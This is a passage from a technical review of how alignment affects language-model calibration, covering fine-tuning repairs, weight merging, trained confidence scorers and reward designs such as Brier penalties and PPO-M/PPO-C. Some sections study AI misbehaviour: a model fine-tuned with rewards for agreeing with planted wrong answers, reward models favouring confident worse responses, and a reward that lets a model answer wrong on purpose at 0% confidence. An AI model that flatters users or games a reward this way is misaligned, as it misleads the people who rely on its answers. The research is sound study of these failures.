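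The theory motivates a second method, regularized CFT, for models that have gone over the threshold. It trains on the text of the questions as well as the answers, which raises accuracy a lot, and adds a calibration term with weight *w* to hold down the resulting overconfidence. Before each pass through the data, it sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top option and finds the accuracy in each bin. If the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.95 but only 70% are right, the target for each question in that bin gives 0.70 to the model's top option and divides the other 0.30 among the remaining options, keeping their ranking. The calibration term is the squared difference between the model's option probabilities and this target.

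The next table shows the ECE and, in brackets, the accuracy on the same sets for different values of *w*.

| Model | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 1.8 | Calibration term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.088 (90%) | 0.154 (84%) | 0.090 (83%) | 0.018 (44%) | 0.000 (25%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.122 (83%) | 0.162 (73%) | 0.047 (60%) | 0.105 (39%) | 0.013 (23%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.100 (88%) | 0.177 (84%) | 0.099 (85%) | 0.004 (49%) | 0.003 (28%) |
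| Mistral-7B | 0.098 (91%) | 0.132 (81%) | 0.098 (83%) | 0.037 (42%) | 0.002 (27%) |

Xiao and colleagues recommend *w* = 1 as a balance between accuracy and calibration. For three of the four models, that setting gives almost the same ECE as using no calibration term and lowers accuracy by 3 to 8 points. The fourth model, Vicuna-7B, has a better ECE at that setting, but its accuracy falls by 23 points. A weight of 0.4 makes the ECE worse for every model.

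With the calibration term alone, the models guess among the four options, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. The term doesn't reward confidence that varies with the question, so the easiest way to satisfy it is to guess and report chance-level confidence. A more promising approach would be to train with *w* = 0 and then fit a temperature, which would keep the 90% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues report temperature scaling only for the original models.

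The accuracies are suspicious because a model that rises from 62% to 90% on academic and medical exams after 3,000 questions probably hasn't gained that much medical knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, the regularized version's accuracy was within about a point of plain CFT's. Overlap between training and test questions would produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't establish that there was any.

### Did the models remain good assistants?

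Fine-tuning on exam answer letters could damage the behavior that preference tuning produced, so Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses from each original model and its CFT version to the same requests. The CFT version won 52% of the comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, 46% for Vicuna-7B, 62% for OLMo-2-7B and 47% for Mistral-7B. The models' win rates against GPT-4 and GPT-4o changed by at most 1.3 points after CFT.

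This is fairly good evidence that the repair did not make the responses noticeably worse. The evidence is weaker for Vicuna-7B, which won only 2.6% and 1% of the contests against the GPT models before the repair, so its win rates could hardly fall further. A third check measures how often a model gives the preferred of two responses a higher probability than the rejected one. Vicuna-7B scored 23%, far below chance, so the measure probably depends a lot on response length.

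These checks all measure response quality. They don't test whether the repaired models still refuse harmful requests, or whether their confidence in free-text answers is better calibrated. Xiao and colleagues leave free-text answers to future work.

### Mixing the base and aligned weights

Hu and colleagues take a different route. Since fine-tuning starts from the base model, the base and aligned versions have the same architecture, and each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other. A merged model takes a weighted average:

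$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

Setting *λ* = 0 gives the base model and *λ* = 1 gives the aligned one. The main results use a version that moves along an arc between the two sets of weights. Moving along a straight line gave nearly the same results, as did a more elaborate method called DARE-TIES. No version needs training or a graphics processor, and labelled questions are needed only to pick the best *λ* for a task.

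The table shows accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum word count.

| Model | *λ* | Accuracy | ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 (base) | 32.7% | 0.059 | 7.8% |
| | 0.5 | 36.5% | 0.049 | 23.7% |
| | 0.9 | 37.7% | 0.064 | 39.2% |
| | 1 (aligned) | 37.7% | 0.191 | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 (base) | 43.6% | 0.063 | 29.4% |
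| | 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.148 | 51.4% |
| | 0.9 | 45.0% | 0.277 | 56.8% |
| | 1 (aligned) | 43.1% | 0.451 | 71.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.037 | 20.3% |
| | 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.219 | 51.9% |
| | 0.8 | 50.6% | 0.312 | 75.6% |
| | 1 (aligned) | 47.8% | 0.478 | 80.6% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, moving the aligned model's weights a tenth of the way back to the base model's removed nearly all the added calibration error on MMLU-Pro without any loss of accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same merge was slightly more accurate than the aligned model and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, compared with 0.198. On GPQA, the merge at *λ* = 0.7 got 33.0% right with an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320 for the aligned model.

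Merging improved accuracy more in the larger Gemma models. On MMLU-Pro, the best merges of the 12B and 27B versions were more than 4 points more accurate than the aligned models and about 2 points more accurate than the base models. The best 4B merge gained less than a point over its aligned model. Both larger merges had an ECE of 0.219, recovering only about 60% of the calibration lost in alignment. The choice of *λ* also mattered less for larger models, and Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default.

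### What merging costs

Hu and colleagues' claim that the merged models beat the aligned model on both accuracy and calibration holds on knowledge tests, but merging also weakened instruction-following. At the recommended *λ* of 0.5, scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 80.6% to 51.9% for Gemma-3-27B and from 73.0% to 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-3-27B at *λ* = 0.8 is a more useful compromise, since it kept most of its instruction-following and recovered a little over a third of the lost calibration. For Llama, even *λ* = 0.9 cut the IFEval score almost in half.

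Safety also fell sharply. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 after alignment, 58.2 at *λ* = 0.9 and 43.2 as a base model. Qwen2.5-7B went from 82.8 to 58.1 at *λ* = 0.9, slightly below the base model's 60.3. Every Qwen merge scored a little lower than the base model, although Hu and colleagues conclude that no merged model is less safe than its base model. On a test of hazardous knowledge, where higher scores are worse, nearly all the merges scored slightly higher than both of the models they came from.

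Hu and colleagues also argue that merging adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. This is a reasonable point about people who want to misuse a model, but it doesn't address the risk for a company whose customers would talk to the merged model.

For Gemma-3-12B, the ECE on MMLU-Pro rose unusually sharply between *λ* = 0.9 and *λ* = 1. It was 0.395 at 0.8, 0.431 at 0.9, 0.533 at 1, 0.548 at 1.1 and 0.565 at 1.2 (values above 1 exaggerate the effects of alignment). The safety scores, and for Llama the IFEval scores, also jumped between 0.9 and 1.

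If merging simply averaged the two models' log odds, it would not produce this jump. For example, if the base model gives its answer to some question a probability of 0.70 and the aligned model gives it 0.992, the merged model would still give 0.988 at *λ* = 0.9. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging log odds, so a sudden change is possible. But the jump could also mean that the merged and unmerged models ran under different conditions, for instance with and without the aligned model's chat format, so that some of the improvement credited to the weights came from the prompt. Running the aligned model through the same merging software at *λ* = 1 would show which explanation is right.

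### Variety and the source of the restored uncertainty

Merging also made the models' outputs more varied, which temperature scaling of option probabilities could not have done. On NoveltyBench, which measures how many different and useful responses a model gives to an open-ended request, some merges of Gemma-3-12B were as useful as the aligned model and gave more varied responses. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in groups of people, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the aligned model and 7.7 for the base model.

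Merging brings in calibrated weights from the base model, so the merged model can be well calibrated even if the aligned model has lost all information about its uncertainty. This makes merging a poor test of what the aligned model still holds. It also requires the base weights, which limits it to open models with both versions available and to developers working on their own models. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment moves a model into a narrow region of low loss and that averaging the weights moves it back toward a broader one, but they did not test this interpretation.

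### Training a model to judge answers

The repairs so far try to fix the probability a model assigns to an answer. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, instead train a model to predict whether an answer is right, using questions with answers graded as right or wrong. This produces a new confidence score, which can be low even when the model gives the same answer every time.

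Fine-tuning on about a thousand graded examples was enough to beat the other methods tested, while prompting alone did not produce good calibration. Scoring an answer takes much less computation than drawing ten samples per question. In a user study, the scores affected how people used the model's answers.

Kapoor and colleagues found that a small classifier on top of the unchanged model did not work well enough. Good results required also changing the model's internal representations, which they did with LoRA. Adding a KL penalty to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original reduced the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. Because LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, a developer could leave the added weights off while the model answers and switch them on to score the answer. Unlike merging the added weights into the model, this would not affect its instruction-following or safety.

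Kapoor and colleagues reported that the trained scores generalized well to new questions. Ranking may carry over better than calibration, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained classifier, so a developer who uses such a score on a new subject will probably need to refit its temperature.

The method's success is only weak evidence that fine-tuning uncovered a private record of uncertainty that survived alignment. Kapoor and colleagues found that many models can estimate the uncertainty of other models as well as their own. A model judging another's answers has no access to the other's internal state, so it must rely on the question and the answer, for example on whether the topic is obscure or the answer looks wrong. The same skill, which is useful in practice, would help it judge its own answers. The failure of the small classifier also suggests that there was no easily readable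 record, because such a record should have been readable without changing the weights.

### Matching a requested distribution is a different skill

Some recent work on fine-tuning uses "calibration" in a different sense. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) train models to produce random outputs that follow a distribution named in the prompt. If a model is asked many times for one number from a normal distribution with a given mean and spread, its answers should look like draws from that distribution. The paper states that this is not calibration about what the model knows.

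They compare two ways of training. The hard-target version trains the model on numbers sampled from the distribution, with the usual next-token loss. The soft-target version trains it to match the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the valid outputs are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model writes one digit per token. The first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6.

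Baldelli and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, nearly all already tuned as assistants. On kinds of distributions not in the training data, training cut the typical error in the sampled numbers by a factor of two to four. Both ways of training worked about equally well, although the hard-target version needed roughly ten times as many updates. Raising the original models' sampling temperature worked less well for every model except the smallest Qwen3, even with the best temperature for each prompt picked after seeing the results.

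The effect also spread to requests such as naming a random city. For Qwen3-14B, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536, and the share of distinct answers in 100 tries rose from 11% to 49%. However, most models lost some ability on school maths problems.

These results show that ordinary log loss can still reshape an aligned model's probabilities, and that about 2,000 synthetic prompts can undo some of the collapse in variety. They don't show that the model has become better at knowing when it is wrong. A wide spread is correct when the model is asked for a random city, because many answers are acceptable, but a question about the third US president has only one right answer, so a wide spread is correct there only if the model is unsure of it.

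The training could even hurt confidence on factual questions, if the models spread probability more widely there too. Their ability to predict ordinary text mostly stayed the same or improved, which suggests that their probabilities did not become flatter everywhere. But the tests of general ability measure accuracy, not confidence, so the effect on calibration as measured on exam questions is unknown.

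## Can reinforcement learning itself reward calibrated confidence?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to state well-calibrated confidence if the reward depends on both the stated number and whether the answer was right. The usual rewards don't do this. A reward for right answers alone doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and reward models trained on human preferences tend to give high confidence a higher score even when the answer is bad.

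### What a reward for right answers leaves out

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer against a known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model also states a confidence *q* in an answer that has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p*, whatever *q* is. A model that always states 100% confidence therefore gets the same expected reward as one that gives the same answers with accurate probabilities. Declining to answer is also rewarded 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

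This reward doesn't favor overstated confidence either. It doesn't constrain *q*, so any push toward 100% has to come from something else in the training.

The Brier score suggests a repair. Pay 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and 1 − *q*² if it is wrong. The expected reward is

$$p\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) + (1-p)\left(1-q^2\right) = 1 - p + 2pq - q^2$$

Completing the square gives an expected reward of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* = *p*, and misstating confidence lowers the expected reward by the square of the error. If *p* is 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, stating 95% earns 0.73 and stating 100% earns 0.70.

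Used alone, this reward has a serious flaw. With *q* = *p* it equals 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when *p* is either 0 or 1. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% therefore earns more than an answer that is 70% likely to be right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding the ordinary reward for a right answer to a Brier penalty:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right}] - \left(q - \mathbf{1}[\text{right}]\right)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

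The expected reward for an accurate confidence *p* is now *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can replace the Brier penalty if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

The logarithmic score is unbounded, so it can fail as a training reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a log penalty applies to the stated confidence, a model that reports its confidence accurately has a negative expected reward unless its answer is at least about 65% likely to be right. Below that threshold, the model does better by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns exactly 0.

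Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next one. It could also give an invalid answer. With the log penalty, it gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy and ECE were both 0. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the log penalty did not cause this collapse, but training an already accurate model on the Brier term alone did.

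### Reward models favor high numbers

RLHF doesn't check responses against known answers, so what it teaches about confidence depends on the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models' scores. They used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is better than the other. They added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each response.

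When two copies of the same response differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score. This is reasonable for the better response of a pair, but they did the same for the worse one. When the worse response had the high score and the better response had the low one, the models chose the worse response much more often than without scores. This result extends Zhou and colleagues' finding about hedging phrases to numerical scores.

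Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, neither of which needs questions with known answers. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each pair, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\right) - \log\sigma\left(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\right)$$

Here *y_c* is the better response, *y_r* the worse one, *h* a high confidence, *l* a low one, and *σ* the logistic function. The loss falls when the reward model gives a higher reward to high confidence on the better response and to low confidence on the worse one. Ordinary PPO then uses the corrected reward model.

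PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence *s* (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), scores the remaining response as *r*, and compares *r* with a running average *r̄* of past scores:

$$r' = r + 2\,(r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

If *r* is 3 and the average is 2, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 3.8 and stating 10% lowers it to 2.2. If *r* is 1, stating 90% lowers the reward to 0.2 and stating 10% raises it to 1.8.

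PPO-C's adjusted reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in *s*, so the best confidence is always 0% or 100%, even if the model is unsure how its response will score. PPO-C can discourage high confidence in poor responses, but it gives the model no incentive to state 70%. PPO-M has a similar weakness because its training data contain only "high" and "low" scores, and preferred responses are not always correct.

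Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, starting from supervised fine-tuned versions. The table covers answers without step-by-step reasoning. "PPO with requests" uses the ordinary reward model but, like PPO-M and PPO-C, asks for confidence in some of the training prompts. MT-Bench measures the quality of replies in conversation.

| Model | Training | ECE, CommonsenseQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | MT-Bench |
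|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | SFT | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.589 | 71.8% | 7.34 |
| | PPO | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.582 | 76.4% | 8.00 |
| | PPO with requests | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.511 | 77.5% | 7.81 |
| | PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.557 | 77.1% | 8.05 |
| | PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.584 | 77.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 0.163 | 0.331 | 0.560 | 77.4% | 7.65 |
| | PPO | 0.177 | 0.334 | 0.559 | 77.5% | 7.84 |
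| | PPO with requests | 0.177 | 0.323 | 0.567 | 77.6% | 7.83 |
| | PPO-M | 0.116 | 0.245 | 0.530 | 76.3% | 7.95 |
| | PPO-C | 0.131 | 0.268 | 0.543 | 75.9% | 7.92 |

Both remedies lowered ECE with little effect on accuracy or conversation quality. The clearest evidence against the ordinary reward model is Llama3-8B's result under "PPO with requests". Its accuracy and ECE on CommonsenseQA add up to almost 100%, so the model gave a confidence close to 100% nearly every time, and its AUROC fell almost to chance. Once the training prompts asked for a confidence number, the reward model pushed that number toward the maximum. Mistral-7B showed no comparable jump.

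The results support some of the paper's other claims less well. It describes plain PPO as harming calibration, but PPO lowered Llama3-8B's ECE on four of the six test sets, mostly because accuracy rose. The remedies also did little to improve discrimination. On SciQ, PPO-M gave Mistral-7B an ECE of only 0.011 with an AUROC of 0.509, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right but not on which questions.

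Adding PPO-M's two comparisons to the DPO loss worked better. On TruthfulQA, it cut a DPO-tuned Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.291 to 0.104 and raised its AUROC from 0.573 to 0.623. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data gave an ECE of 0.212 and an AUROC of 0.567. The model's MT-Bench score hardly changed.

### A Brier reward for reasoning models

Damani and colleagues had answer keys, so they could use a proper scoring rule. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that receive more reward than the group's average. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

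The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each requiring facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They tested the model on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six unrelated sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. The confidence figures in the table are for stated confidence, except the classifier's.

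| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right/wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Right/wrong reward plus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

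After training on the right/wrong reward, the model stated about 100% confidence for everything, since its accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA and the other sets, and its AUROC is exactly chance. The base model's confidence had been around 93%, so the training removed what little variation there was. ECE still fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, but it rose on the other sets, where accuracy hardly changed.

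The Brier penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. It also did slightly better than the separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

Calibration transferred only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the ECE of 0.21 was half the base model's but still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the stated confidences in different answers often added up to more than 100%, which cannot be right if only one answer is correct. Transfer was also partial after training on 15,000 maths problems. With the Brier penalty, ECE was 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 with the right/wrong reward.

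Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Damani and colleagues varied the two separately. Asking the model trained on right/wrong rewards to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and telling the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09.

They also repeated the training on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a more relevant test of repair because this model had already been through post-training. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.79 at the start, 0.38 after training on the right/wrong reward and 0.09 with the Brier penalty. On the six other datasets, the Brier penalty cut ECE from 0.48 to 0.20 and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65. Qwen3-8B's ECE fell less, from 0.34 to 0.23 on HotpotQA and from 0.28 to 0.17 on the other datasets. Stated confidence can therefore improve substantially after ordinary alignment,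 although the model may be learning a new skill instead of recovering an old one.

### Token probabilities after reasoning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied the probability of the token that gives the model's decision. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which were overconfident at the start. They trained the models on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or a content-moderation dataset, then tested them on new questions from the same source and on an unfamiliar dataset of the same kind (OpenBookQA for common sense, XSTest for moderation).

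Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to give the label directly. GRPO trained them to reason first, with a reward of 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the 8B model, and the last column shows results for the repair Yaldiz and colleagues propose.

| Test set | Before | SFT | GRPO | Calibration-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
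| OpenBookQA (unfamiliar) | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest (unfamiliar) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set, but mainly by making the models more accurate, while their confidence stayed near 100%. So the experiment shows that reinforcement learning failed to fix overconfidence, not that it caused it. The comparison with SFT is uneven because only the GRPO models reasoned before answering. For both methods, the researchers chose the training checkpoint by its results on the test set, which makes the results look better than they are.

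Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of them. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so it had almost no responses with a moderate probability to reinforce. The reasoning strongly affected the decision. When they replaced it with reasoning from a different question that supported a different label, the decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new label's probability was again close to 1.

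They conclude that the decision token just copies the conclusion of the reasoning. The probability of "B" after a paragraph arguing for B measures how clearly the paragraph argues for B. Any doubt about the question would show up earlier, in which argument the model happens to write. The copied probability can still be informative. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the average probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method.

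The proposed repair replaces the GRPO loss at the decision token with a log loss. The target is 1 for the chosen label if the answer is right, and is spread evenly over all the options if it is wrong. This gave lower ECE than ordinary GRPO in all twelve comparisons, usually with about the same accuracy.

The target is still too high, though. If 70% of a group of similar answers are right and there are five options, the average target for the chosen label is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. With two options it is 0.85. On the moderation set, the 8B model is 88.5% accurate, so its average target is about 94%. That gap of 0.058 is most of the 0.071 in the table. Xie and colleagues' similar loss largely avoids this because it spreads the target for wrong answers over the whole vocabulary.

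Recalibrating the model afterwards can replace some of this training. Yaldiz and colleagues used labelled moderation examples to fit isotonic regression, a rising step function that maps confidence to accuracy. For the 8B model, this cut ECE on moderation from 0.107 to 0.041 after ordinary GRPO and from 0.071 to 0.038 after the calibration-aware version. On XSTest, the 8B model had lower ECE with ordinary GRPO and recalibration than with the calibration-aware version (0.016 against 0.035), but the 4B model had much higher ECE (0.110 against 0.039).

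### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

If a bad reward damages calibration, a deliberately terrible one should damage it a lot. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, using GRPO and prompts that contained planted wrong answers. The model received +1 for agreeing with the wrong answers, −1 for contradicting them and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. A control model received supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

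On 1,000 MMLU questions without planted answers, the ECE of the option probabilities was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model rewarded for agreeing. The rise of 0.006 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the "collapse" in the title. Training lasted only 750 steps, and in two of three sampled prompts the model already corrected the planted answer before training. Sahoo attributes this resistance to instruction tuning, so the starting model was probably already aligned and somewhat overconfident.

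Sahoo then recalibrated all three models with matrix scaling, which multiplies the log probabilities of the options by a fitted matrix and adds a constant to each. Sahoo fitted the scaling on 200 questions and tested it on the other 800. The ECE fell to 0.060 for the starting model, 0.037 for the control and 0.042 for the model rewarded for agreeing.

The difference between 0.042 and 0.037 doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that some damage was beyond the reach of recalibration. Chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.04 with 800 answers in 11 bins, and the model with the bad reward ended up better calibrated than the starting one. Recalibration worked about as well as this test could detect, but it had little added damage to repair.

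### Does grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, extends the argument about right/wrong rewards to the tests that developers use to compare models. Two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, but one says "I don't know" to the rest while the other guesses. If a tenth of the guesses are right, the cautious model scores 60 and the guesser 64. The paper argues that developers who tune models for such tests will end up with models that guess. It proposes changing how the main existing tests are scored, since a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the existing ones.

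The argument starts from the view that base models must make some errors even if their training text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but on this account the grading discourages such admissions.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Humanity's Last Exam does report calibration error, but separately from the accuracy score.

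The logic is sound, but it only explains why a model answers when it is unsure and doesn't explain why it overstates its confidence. The guesser would still score 64 if it added "I'm only 10% sure" to each guess. Test scores also affect the model only through the choices developers make in training. The bias that Leng and colleagues found comes from reward models trained on preferences, so new scoring rules for benchmarks would not remove it.

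Rewarding abstention also has limits. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, answering has the higher expected reward only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, so the model learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. When Damani and colleagues trained with this reward and then asked the model for its confidence, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the right/wrong reward and 0.03 with the Brier penalty. They also suspect that a model rewarded for abstaining stops attempting hard questions and so learns less from them. This reward may still be enough for users who only need the model to abstain when it is probably wrong.

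### The algorithm or the reward?

Poor calibration in stated confidence comes mainly from the reward. Damani and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions with the same algorithm, changing only the reward. The right/wrong reward produced a model that stated about 100% confidence for everything, and the other reward produced a nearly calibrated model. It isn't clear why the right/wrong reward raised stated confidence at all. It may train reasoning that sounds more certain, which then leads the model to state a higher number.

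Exponential tilting sharpens answer probabilities even if every reward is correct. If the model instead states its confidence as a number scored by a proper rule, the true chance of being right has the highest expected reward, so concentrating probability on that number does no harm. Consistent with this, Yaldiz and colleagues had to replace the reinforcement learning loss on the decision token with log loss.

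The Brier penalty can only be computed if each answer can be marked right or wrong, so it can't be used for most of what people ask an assistant, such as advice or help with an essay. PPO-M and PPO-C work without answer keys, but they use human preference as a substitute for correctness.

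## Does the uncertainty information survive preference tuning?

Much of the uncertainty information probably survives in the open models that researchers have tested, but few studies measure this directly, and their results conflict. Recalibration can correct confidence that is too high, but if tuning has left a model equally confident in every answer, no remapping can identify the answers a user should doubt. A fall in calibration error is therefore weak evidence that the information survived. Better evidence would be that the aligned model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the base model's did.

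### Two models that look equally overconfident

Suppose a base model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on half of a set of questions and 0.6 on the other half, and is right exactly that often. Two developers each tune a copy of it without changing any of its answers, producing models A and B. Model A gives 0.99 on the first half and 0.90 on the second. Model B gives 0.97 on every question.

| | Base | Model A | Model B |
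|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the two halves | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.195 | 0.220 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Brier score after the best remapping | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.1875 |

Before any repair, the two tuned models have similar ECEs and Brier scores. With labelled questions, a developer can map Model A's 0.99 to 0.9 and its 0.90 to 0.6, which exactly restores the base model's confidence. The best remapping for Model B turns 0.97 into 0.75. This brings its ECE to zero, but its Brier score is still 0.0225 worse than the base model's because of the lost resolution. If a person checks the least confident half of the answers, 10% of Model A's remaining answers are wrong, compared with 25% of Model B's.

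Temperature scaling makes this easy to miss because it leaves Model B, which has lost the information, with a lower ECE than Model A. The best single T for Model A is about 2.6, which gives confidences of 0.85 and 0.70 and an ECE of 0.07. For Model B, a T of 3.2 brings the ECE to zero.

### Comparing base and aligned versions

Tian and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B and found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the AUC of the model's probabilities. They show the comparison only in a chart. AUC is the relevant measure because it rises when the model is more accurate on the answers it is most confident in. Model B would show a fall in AUC.

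Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found the opposite for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro. They measured confidence in three ways: the average token probability over the whole response, the confidence the model stated as a number, and the amount of hedging in its wording, as judged by another model. At every model size, the aligned versions had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the base versions on all three measures. Across the 80 models in the study, ECE and AUROC were only weakly related, so neither can replace the other.

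The prompt probably favored the aligned models. It asked for brief reasoning, an answer, a number and hedged wording in a fixed format that base models aren't trained to follow. The researchers discarded responses in the wrong format. They also noticed that, for their smallest models, the judge treated responses that ignored the instructions as uncertain. Many of those responses were also wrong, which raised the measured AUROC.

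Huang and colleagues (2024) also found that semantic entropy usually ranked answers better for the Llama-2-7B chat model than for the base model. Their model was much smaller than the Llama-2-70B that Tian and colleagues used, and they measured confidence differently.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group that introduced the rank-calibration error) has the largest set of matched pairs, with five base models and their aligned versions. The study tested them on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many about little-known subjects, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The aligned models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 as their base versions did. With plain-text prompts instead of the chat format, the increase was smaller but still at least fourfold in the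 three model families tested that way.

Those counts reflect both calibration and ranking. If tuning raises every confidence score but keeps the order, more answers reach 0.95, and the added answers are ones the base model was less sure of. The next table, calculated from the paper's counts, separates answers at or above 0.95 from the rest. Each cell gives the base model first and the aligned model second.

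| Model | Accuracy | Answers at 0.95 or above | Right among those | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% → 42% | 11% → 25% | 96% → 75% | 47% → 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% → 38% | 9% → 31% | 97% → 74% | 41% → 22% |
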